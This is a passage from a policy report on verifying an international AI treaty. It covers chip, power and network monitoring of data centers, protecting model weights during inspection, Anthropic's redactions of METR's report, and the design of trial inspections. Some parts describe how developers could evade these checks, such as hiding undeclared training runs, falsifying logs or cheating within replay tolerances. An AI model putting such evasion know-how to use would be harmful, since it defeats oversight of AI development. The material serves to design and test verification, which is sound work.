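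### The layers of checking and how ready they are

Three other groups have set out ways to check such sites. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper published by RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six "layers", each meant to be able to expose a violation by itself. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues ask which kinds of agreement governments could verify. The third group, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, produced a six-page brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*. These opinions are not independent, because Baker, Harack, Trager and Scher all took part in the expert meeting behind the UN brief, and Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report.

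Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of chips are accurately reported and allowed, and that there are no large undeclared uses, at known sites or anywhere else. A verification system is only about as good as its performance on the weaker task.

The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each measure would take to design and put in place. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments everywhere respond as urgently as the United States did after the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the numbers. The right-hand column shows who would have the relevant knowledge.

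| Layer | Time to put in place | Who knows most |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Registry: under 1 year. Custody records along the supply chain: 1–3 years. Chips that report their location: 2–4 years | Chipmakers for new chips, cloud operators for installed ones |
| Declarations of chip use | Under 1 year, but weak without other checks | Cloud operator for chips and hours, developer for the purpose of each job |
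| On-site checks | Counting and cameras: under 1 year. Joint control of what enters and leaves: under 2 years | Site operator and its contractors |
| Network monitoring | Limits on links between groups of chips: 1–2 years | Cloud operator and equipment supplier for the wiring, developer for what the traffic means |
| Power monitoring | Site totals: 1–2 years. Sensors for chip activity: 1–3 years | Utility for the site, operator for each rack, developer for the job behind a reading |
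| Re-running part of a job | 1–5 years | Developer |
| Secure monitoring hardware in or beside chips | 2–5 years | Chipmakers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under 1 year | Staff at any of these companies |
| National intelligence | Under 1 year for most methods | Intelligence services |

*Chip tracking.* New chips are easier to track than those already in use because they come from fewer than 20 factories. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Millions of chips are already in use, and as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, because they don't expect such searches to work reliably against a determined government.

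Harack and colleagues would build verification around declarations, because a specific claim about a specific site gives inspectors something to test. The UN board describes a version in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company checks the notification before granting access to the chips. The board considers this technically feasible now. It would be less effective for a developer that owns its data centers.

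On-site checks such as counting chips and installing cameras need no new technology, so the obstacle is political. Governments may not want foreign inspectors near chips that their armed forces use, and Harack and colleagues advise them to start keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment. Companies also have secrets to protect, which affects how close an inspector may get to the machines. Scher and colleagues argue in their draft agreement that there is plenty of precedent for governments continuously monitoring private facilities.

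The simpler form of network monitoring limits how chips are wired together. An operator would arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer text questions efficiently, but they would be very inefficient for a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this limit one of the most promising options if governments need something soon. However, it might prevent a site from generating images or video, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken it.

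The more ambitious form is a device that records a sample of the data passing between chips so that it can be compared with the declared job. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring devices that sit outside the chips, and think some could be ready after several months of focused work. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make a complete verification system possible.

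Power sensors would help inspectors add up how much work the chips had done and compare it with the declared jobs. The totals won't match exactly even when the developer is honest. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. The developer would have to explain the difference.

Small errors matter under a low cap. Over a year, the 100-megawatt site could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization. If inspectors accounted for 99% of that, the remaining 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be about one-eleventh of California's threshold but nine times the draft agreement's cap. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for uses of thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a drafter who wanted a 10^24 cap could not assume that these methods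 would enforce it.

In re-running, the developer hands over a job's code, data and saved weights, and a secure data center that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the job to check whether the results match. This would reveal far more about the job than a power meter could. But no such data center exists, and Scher and Thiergart think building one could take up to six years.

*Hardware in or beside chips.* A chip, or a sealed processor next to it, could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Baker and colleagues think a record kept by the chip itself would give the clearest view of what chips do, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to be trusted against a government. According to the UN board, experts disagree completely about whether such hardware could work between rival states. Optimists expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars,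 while pessimists think it is impossible.

*Whistleblowers and interviews.* Large projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Governments could set up reporting channels quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose a small, loyal team. Automation could also leave fewer people who know enough to report anything.

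Intelligence agencies can use satellites to spot the construction of a data center and its power supply, though the images probably can't show whether it will hold AI chips. Agencies can also look for unusual purchases or recruit people inside a project. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying could give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers, so it can't replace cooperation.

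The quickest measures can therefore establish roughly how many chips there are, where they are and who controls them. Obligations for the next year or two should rely mostly on these measures. Rules about what the chips compute depend on slower measures, so the treaty could phase in those rules as the equipment passes its tests.

### How much only developers know

Developers have much less exclusive knowledge of the site than of the computing job. Chipmakers, utilities, cloud operators and builders know most of the facts about a site, and a drafter could set the declaration rule for the 100-megawatt example with their help alone.

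These sources sometimes belong to the same company. Google designs chips, operates a cloud and develops AI, so the main outside checks on it would be the factory that makes the chips and the utility that supplies the site. A developer that generates its own electricity also removes the utility as a check.

Only the developer can readily show which model the chips were training, how much of their peak speed they achieved, and whether a batch of generated answers went to users or into reinforcement learning. A cloud operator may see the traffic and the hours of use without being able to interpret them. Former employees could explain a good deal, but their knowledge goes out of date.

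Developers also know what they intend to build next. If they expect to train efficiently over slow network links within a year, a limit on network wiring may be obsolete before enough states ratify the treaty. Outside researchers can read the published work but not developers' private results. These plans and results are probably the most useful information a developer could give a drafter about data centers, but they are also hard to check.

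Designing the layers didn't require a frontier developer either. The RAND, Oxford and Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports list no frontier developer as an author's employer, although Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, some of whom had worked in industry. Outsiders couldn't supply measurements from working sites, which is one reason so many of the estimates are imprecise. Developers and cloud operators could improve the estimates by providing reference readings for common jobs, typical utilization figures and the usual gap between declared and measured work.

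A drafter should first collect the chip, power and cloud records, then ask the developer to explain any inconsistencies. Most of its answers would then be about specific discrepancies, which inspectors can follow up at the site.

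## Protecting model weights and trade secrets during inspection

An inspector who finds that a data center's records are inconsistent will ask the developer for logs, code or an interview with the engineers who ran the job. Any of these could expose secrets the developer wants to keep from rivals. This concern is legitimate, but a developer that had broken the rules would raise it too. Drafters therefore need methods for answering the inspector's question without revealing the secrets, and a procedure for cases where the developer says no such method exists.

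### What a developer could lose

The table lists the possible losses in rough order of harm, but the order is a judgment. A developer might rank its training methods above its weights, because a model goes out of date within months while a good method can improve several generations of models.

| What could leak | Harm | How much an inspector needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody can recall stolen copies | Rarely needs to hold them, but may need to confirm that a model is the declared one |
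| Training methods | Rivals could train better models on the same chips | Sometimes, to count compute or check a ban on certain research |
| Site security details | They could help a thief reach the weights, though the operator can change many of them afterward | Some, since inspectors will see doors, cameras and cables anyway |
| Training data | Expensive to collect, and may include personal or licensed material | Mainly for repeating part of a training run |
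| Customer information | Falls mostly on the customers | Hardly ever, beyond total hours of use |
| Compute records | They hint at what the company is working on | Nearly always |

Inspectors mostly don't need the information that would do the most harm if it leaked, which makes protecting it easier than it looks. They could do much of their work from compute records, without access to the weights. But companies guard those records too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish. Training methods are the hardest to protect, because an inspector checking a ban on certain research has to ask which methods the developer uses.

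### Limiting outgoing data

Model weights are valuable, but they are very large, and a thief has to get all that data out of the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits.

At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

At 1 megabit per second: 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

An operator that limits all its outgoing links to 1 megabit per second therefore has about three months to notice a theft. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each, losing some quality, would need about 46 days. Without that compression, a limit of about 250 kilobits per second would stretch the theft to a year. The limit has to cover every outgoing link, including those that maintenance contractors use.

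A site that serves the public can't work under a limit of 1 megabit per second, which is enough for only 625 users if each token takes four bytes and each user receives 50 tokens a second. A site with a million simultaneous users would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and a thief who took over that link could send out the weights in 83 minutes. Such a site would also need software that checks whether outgoing data are answers to users.

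Developers and inspectors both benefit if a model's weights can't leave the data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep them there and monitoring the site closely. Otherwise, inspectors would have to look for copies of the model everywhere else.

Inspectors need to take very little data out of the site. A team that left each day with 100 kilobytes of notes, roughly 40 pages of text, would need about 27,000 years to carry out a terabyte. A memory card is a greater danger, because one the size of a fingernail can hold the whole model. Searching bags and keeping personal devices out of the machine hall protects the weights from a visiting inspector better than any network setting.

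These measures do little to protect training methods. A 10-kilobyte description of a new technique would cross the 1-megabit-per-second link in less than a tenth of a second, and an engineer could remember the main idea without writing anything down. To protect methods, the treaty has to control what inspectors see.

### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers a precedent for protecting trade secrets during inspection. It allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to visit commercial chemical plants, whose owners have formulas and processes to protect. For challenge inspections, its Verification Annex provides for managed access, in which inspectors work under negotiated limits that let them answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets.

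The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

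This exchange would work well in a data center. The operator could cover screens and replace customer and project names in the logs with codes. Inspectors would choose racks at random and compare the chips with the declaration. If the operator closed off one hall, it would have to show by other means, such as cabling and power readings, that the chips inside couldn't be part of an undeclared training run.

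The convention also has a Confidentiality Annex, which governs what happens to information after inspectors collect it. Only people who need the information may see it, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission handles disputes over breaches. But under the annex, the OPCW is not liable if a staff member leaks information. A chemical company may be able to accept that risk, but a frontier developer whose weights leaked could lose much of its value in a day, so the safest rule is that the inspecting agency never holds the weights. This would rule out the *If Anyone Builds It* draft's provision that the agency may ask for checkpoints, unless it examined them at the developer's site.

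Managed access mainly requires staff time and some delay, and governments could use it now. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine industrial inspections under its confidentiality rules. Challenge inspections are less proven, because no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Covered equipment can also hide a violation, and this weakness would be worse for AI. A chemical inspector can often check for a violation by testing for a listed substance, but a chip looks exactly the same whether its training run is prohibited or permitted.

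### Equipment that reports only an agreed answer

OPCW inspectors bring their own instruments for analyzing samples. The instruments' software can run in a "blinded" mode, in which it compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and displays only the matches. This lets inspectors check for those chemicals without seeing the plant's other ingredients.

An AI inspector's device could read a site's activity counters and report only whether the total exceeded a threshold. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious version, a sealed processor beside each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. They think engineers could design and test one form of this device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The cost would depend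 mostly on how many chips needed one.

A device that answers only yes or no can still leak a lot if inspectors can choose the questions freely. Twenty questions of the form "is the total above this number?" would narrow a figure down to about one millionth of its possible range. The technical annex should specify the questions and how often inspectors may ask them.

The unsolved problem is how both sides can trust the device. The developer may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector may fear that the developer has altered its readings. A partial remedy is to build several identical devices and let the developer take apart a random selection before the inspector installs one of the rest. This would probably catch crude tampering, but a capable intelligence service might hide a flaw in the chip design that neither side would find.

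### Secure rooms

Inspectors can answer some questions only by reading code or documents themselves. A developer can provide a locked room whose computers have no outside connection, ban phones from it, and check the inspectors' notes before they leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarize material too sensitive to share directly, although inspectors would then need a reason to trust the AI.

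This method is available today and needs little equipment. It mainly requires skilled labor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study a single question at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 28 person-weeks, not counting the time Anthropic staff spent answering questions.

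A secrecy agreement helps protect trade secrets, but inspectors will remember some of what they read, and one who later advises another developer may use an idea unintentionally. A developer that checks inspectors' notes for trade secrets can also remove evidence against itself, so the inspecting agency should keep a sealed copy of the original notes at the site.

Some Nvidia chips have a protected mode in which they run only code that both the developer and the inspector have approved, and neither sees the other's data. An inspector could use this mode to test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that current chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government, the most important attacker to defend against under a treaty.

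### Replaying or proving a training run

Inspectors may also need evidence that a declared training run took place as described, because a developer could invent a harmless run to account for chips used for something else. Replaying parts of the run in a secure data center could expose such a deception. During the run, the developer would send inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint, which reveals nothing useful about the weights but changes if anyone alters the file. Afterward, inspectors would randomly choose stretches between checkpoints to repeat, and compare each result with the fingerprinted checkpoint at the end of the stretch.

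The sample can be small. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 stretches and falsifies 5% of them. Replaying 60 stretches at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The replay would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 0.6% of the original run's compute, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 at 40% utilization.

The secure data center is the expensive part. It would also be the most attractive target for spies in the system, because it would hold the weights, code and data of every developer under inspection. When inspectors replay a declared run, chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Inspectors therefore have to accept small mismatches, and a developer might hide cheating within that tolerance. Even if the replay confirms the declared run, inspectors still have to account for the site's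 remaining chip-hours.

A cryptographic proof would let the secrets stay with the developer. The developer would publish a fingerprint of its model and then produce a short mathematical proof that a computation used exactly that model. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a prototype called FlashProve that does this for a model's answers, and suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that multiple applies to computing power, proving a random 1% of answers would add 70% to 95% to the computing power needed to produce all of them.

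FlashProve covers answers from a finished model, so it can't show how a developer trained that model. It also can't show whether the developer sent the answers to users or used them for reinforcement learning, and neither can a power meter.

### What each level of access lets an auditor conclude

These methods are useful only if they give inspectors enough access to support a firm conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They designed the levels for safety and security audits of companies, but a drafter could use the same scale for treaty inspections.

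| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides | Claims about a particular system hold up, provided that the company's information is accurate | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A judgment on risks across the company, but without ruling out serious deception | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
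| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | A firmer judgment across the company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent checking to expose deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything that matters to the result | Not yet feasible |

Rival governments would want something close to AAL-4, since each would assume that the other might cheat. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels out of reach for both technical and organizational reasons. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, and argue that greater physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government might accept cameras and resident inspectors that a company would never offer a private auditor. Physical access helps more with counting chips than with finding out what they compute.

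### What Anthropic redacted from METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what can happen when an outsider gets deep access but can't publish what it found. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR says Anthropic shared metrics on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

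METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted information as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

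Readers can still examine the benchmark analysis. Its main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From these figures alone, readers can't tell whether "about twice" is a better summary than "somewhat faster." They also can't check METR's estimate that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up, or judge whether some bottleneck will soon slow it down.

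Anthropic's reason is plausible. An analysis of bottlenecks would show a rival where to spend its money, and a treaty meant to slow AI development shouldn't require publications that speed it up. But the same reason could be used to withhold a great deal of information that wouldn't help anyone train a model. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." That sentence would be almost useless to a rival, but it changes how a reader would interpret the public claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

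Other reviews by METR had different terms and outcomes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but didn't redact any of it. They worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had seen much less that Anthropic might want removed. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages left out of the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence from an earlier report, so an evaluator may read secrets without being asked to judge whether they need to be secret.

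A redaction at least shows readers that something is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, partway through and before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it. A treaty should require inspectors to record every check that the developer declined or ended early.

### Settling a disputed claim

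*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also make it harder for a company to hire friendly evaluators unnoticed. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Between rival states, a good deal of redaction would be unavoidable, so the treaty needs a way to tell whether a redaction protects a real secret or just hides inconvenient evidence.

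A few questions would rule out the weakest secrecy claims. Withholding information protects nothing if it is already in a published paper or a chip supplier's records. If a rival couldn't act on the information, the developer should explain what harm it expects from disclosure. Many secrets also become less valuable with time. A forecast for a model due in March is much less sensitive in June, so the developer could release it after a delay. A range may also be as useful to the inspector as an exact figure.

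For claims that survive those questions, the treaty could use a neutral reviewer who sees the withheld material. A workable rule might be:

1. The developer lists each item separately and says who could use it, how, and for how long.
2. The inspector says which question the item would help answer and whether a range, a delayed figure or a yes-or-no answer would do.
3. If they still disagree, the reviewer examines the item at the developer's site within ten days.
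4. The reviewer upholds the claim, orders a substitute, or opens the item to the inspector in a secure room. The reviewer also states publicly whether the withheld material supports or weakens the inspector's conclusion.
5. If the developer refuses to admit the reviewer, inspectors assume the least favorable plausible answer.

Under this rule, Anthropic could have kept its bottleneck analysis private while a reviewer told readers whether it supported METR's conclusion. The algorithmic progress estimates might have appeared as a range, and the forecasts after a delay. The rule's last step matters most, because without it a guilty developer would always do better by refusing. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the host to show compliance but has no equivalent reviewer, since its confidentiality commission deals with disputes over leaks.

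A dispute in Britain shows how far current practice is from such a rule. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report or a reason for each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic refused on December 4. Its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), gave one general reason for all the redactions and accepted that they make METR's work hard to verify. The letter also mentioned a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. Enforcing that limit would require measurements much like the ones Anthropic had redacted.

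Byrne (2026) replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that a reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. That is correct about Anthropic's stated reason, but the company might still worry about leaks, or about every other parliament making the same request. A committee of politicians would also struggle to judge whether a training metric would help a rival, so it is better suited to receiving a reviewer's findings than to doing the review itself.

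Finding suitable reviewers would be difficult. Most people who can judge the value of a training secret have worked for a frontier developer or might want to. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict check that person's work. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period between industry and audit jobs. Under a treaty, nationality would also matter, since neither the US nor China would be likely to let the other's officials read its companies' training methods. The two governments could agree in advance on a list of reviewers from other countries, who would work in pairs.

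Attackers would target those reviewers too. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models in March. It also disclosed that in May someone had probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A reviewer with secrets from both American and Chinese developers would need much stronger protection, and it would be safer to leave the material at the developer's site.

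## Hosting trial inspections

Most procedures for inspecting an AI data center have been proposed but not tried. A trial inspection at a real site would show whether a procedure tells inspectors what they need to know, how much it costs and which secrets it exposes. Drafters can easily fix a bad procedure before it goes into a treaty, but once the treaty is in force, a correction may need the consent of governments that have learned to exploit the mistake.

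A trial inspection needs a working site, and few organizations besides frontier developers and cloud companies have a suitable one. Hosting is therefore one of the most useful things a developer could offer, but it also gives the developer many chances to influence the result.

### Rehearsals at chemical plants

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to write inspection rules for private factories. In 1988 the Conference on Disarmament, their forum in Geneva, urged governments to hold "national trial inspections" at their own sites. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently done so, partly to get private industry used to inspectors.

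Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, used more than 40 of these trials to estimate the staff and budget that the treaty's inspectorate would need. Estimates at the time for a single type of chemical plant ranged from three inspectors for three days to ten inspectors for five days (9 to 50 inspector-days). Ross and colleagues concluded that only settled procedures could narrow the range. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty setting a budget until someone had timed an inspection.

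The trials were seriously limited because each country used only its own citizens as inspectors. The hosts had less to hide from fellow citizens than from foreigners, and everyone spoke the same language. Ross and colleagues expected international teams to need interpreters and more detailed procedures.

The United States and the Soviet Union went further by exchanging visits between June 1990 and February 1991. Soviet delegations toured American chemical weapons sites and two commercial plants, AKZO's in West Virginia and DuPont's in New Jersey. The visits let each side check the other's data and develop procedures for the treaty, which was still under negotiation. They are the closest precedent for a frontier developer opening its site to a rival government's inspectors.

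### A mock bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a nuclear warhead in 2008 and 2009, swapping roles for the exercise (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The British, who have nuclear weapons, played inspectors from a country without them, while the Norwegians played hosts who had promised to dismantle their last ten bombs. The exercise took place in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The "bomb" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody could learn how to build a real one. VERTIC, a nonprofit that studies verification, observed the exercise.

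The inspectors first visited in December 2008 to agree on what they could do. In June 2009 they returned to follow one bomb through dismantlement. The hosts took away phones and watches, covered sensitive equipment and read the inspectors' notes. A jointly designed detector showed a green light if a sealed container held the declared material and a red light if it didn't. The inspectors used it four times, and the light was green each time. They reported that they were highly confident they had tracked the declared object from start to finish, and the hosts were satisfied that they had protected their secrets.

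These conclusions are weaker than they sound. The two countries had tested the detector beforehand, but their account of the exercise mentions no attempt to deceive it and no team that tried to extract secrets from the inspectors' notes. The inspectors also used the hosts' equipment inside the laboratory without checking it for tampering.

The practical failures were more informative, and a drafter at a desk would probably have missed most of them. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Both sides thought they had settled most questions on the first visit, but then found many details still to negotiate.

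The inspectors in the exercise could follow the object, but they couldn't confirm that it had started as a bomb of the declared type, and neither side could solve this problem. An inspector who records the power use of a known AI job as a reference would have a similar difficulty, because the developer might supply an unusual job.

Personal relations also affect a trial's result. Norway and the United Kingdom noticed that the teams became friendlier during the week, which built trust but made it harder to stay detached. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes an American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 in which the players' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt. Organizers should therefore repeat a trial with different people before relying on its result.

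### A trial at an AI data center

An AI trial could borrow the preliminary visit, the escorts and the independent observer from these exercises. It should also include deliberate cheating and an attempt at spying. The design below is an illustration.

Inspectors need a specific claim to test, such as "Apart from the declared runs, no training run in this hall used more than 10^23 FLOP in the past 30 days." 10^23 FLOP is the level above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models.

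A hall with 2,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 would be large enough for a trial inspection. At 40% utilization, it could perform about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. A training run at the limit would need about 5% of that. It would take 35 hours on the whole hall or 29 days on 100 chips. The trial should include both patterns, since the second is probably much harder to spot among ordinary work.

The host declares its chips, their serial numbers and wiring, and every job above 10^22 FLOP, and signs the declaration as accurate. A neutral referee then introduces the errors, with help from two contacts at the company who promise not to tell their colleagues.

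The referee plants 30 discrepancies. Four are real undeclared training runs, which take up about a fifth of the hall's capacity for the month. The other 26 are cheaper to stage, such as an unlisted rack, a training job labeled as serving users, missing hours in a log, or a power meter that reads too low. The referee doesn't tell the inspectors how many there are, because they might stop looking once they had found that many. The records should also contain innocent irregularities, such as broken chips and restarted jobs.

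Organizers might plant only the kinds of cheating they already know how to catch. A separate team of engineers should therefore hide some of the training runs however it likes and receive a bonus for each one the inspectors miss.

*The search for secrets.* The referee also plants invented secrets at the site, such as a fictional customer and a training technique that doesn't work. After the inspection, an attack team gets all the inspectors' notes, photographs and readings, and asks the inspectors what they remember. If the team recovers an invented secret, it has demonstrated a leak without harming the host.

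The attack team should also estimate some real figures, such as utilization, and only the referee should know whether the estimates are right. A second team should make the same estimates from public information alone. If the second team can only put utilization between 20% and 60%, but the attack team correctly narrows it to between 33% and 37%, the inspection would let a rival estimate utilization ten times more precisely.

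The referee reports the share of discrepancies found, the number of false accusations, the secrets recovered, and the staff time and computing lost. The organizers should set a pass mark for each measure before the trial. Otherwise a government that wants the procedure and a company that dislikes it will disagree about whether detecting 70% of the discrepancies is a success.

The organizers should publish the plan in advance and the results within 60 days, whatever the outcome. They should report how often inspectors missed each type of discrepancy. If the engineers find a reliable way to hide a run, the details should go only to the drafters until someone has a remedy.

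### What the numbers can prove

A procedure can be useful even if it usually fails. Suppose that one check catches a violation 20% of the time. Ten independent checks fail only if all ten miss it:

chance of catching the violation = 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

This works only if the checks are independent. If all ten rely on the same activity log and the developer manages to falsify it half the time, the chance of catching the violation falls to about 45%. The checks also have to happen before the run ends. A 90-day run with monthly checks would have only three, which would catch the violation 49% of the time.

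More checks also mean more false alarms. If each independent check has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant site, ten checks have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A trial that measured only how often checks detect violations would not reveal this problem.

Small trials say surprisingly little about how often inspectors miss a violation. If they find all ten planted discrepancies, it is tempting to conclude that they miss almost nothing. But inspectors who miss 26% of discrepancies would still find all ten about one time in twenty:

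(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 5%

At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could therefore be as high as 26%, or 39% if they found only nine of the ten. To show that the miss rate is no more than 10%, they would need to find 29 out of 29, which is why the illustrative trial has 30. To show that it is no more than 5%, they would need to find 59 out of 59.

Even 30 discrepancies are too few if some types are harder to find than others. The four hidden training runs matter most, and even if inspectors found all four, their true miss rate for such runs could be as high as 53%. Planting 30 full-sized runs in one month would require more computing power than the hall has. Eight similar trials with four runs each would lower that limit to about 9% if inspectors found all 32. One company is unlikely to volunteer for eight trials, so several would have to take turns.

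These limits also hold only if real violations resemble the planted ones. A government that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors had been worst at detecting, so inspectors would probably catch a smaller share of real violations than of planted ones.

### What developers have allowed so far

Developers already let outsiders test their models. For example, White (2026) mentions Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, on the safety and security of its models. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. Treaty inspectors would also need to know what the chips have been used for, which tests of a model's capabilities don't show.

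In a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture that month. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On October 15, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that also studied the speed of the company's research.

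Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that the team has six members. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, and it can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which include customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. As written, these terms are much better than those for METR's study of research speed, which began in August, before the pledge. The terms for that study let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

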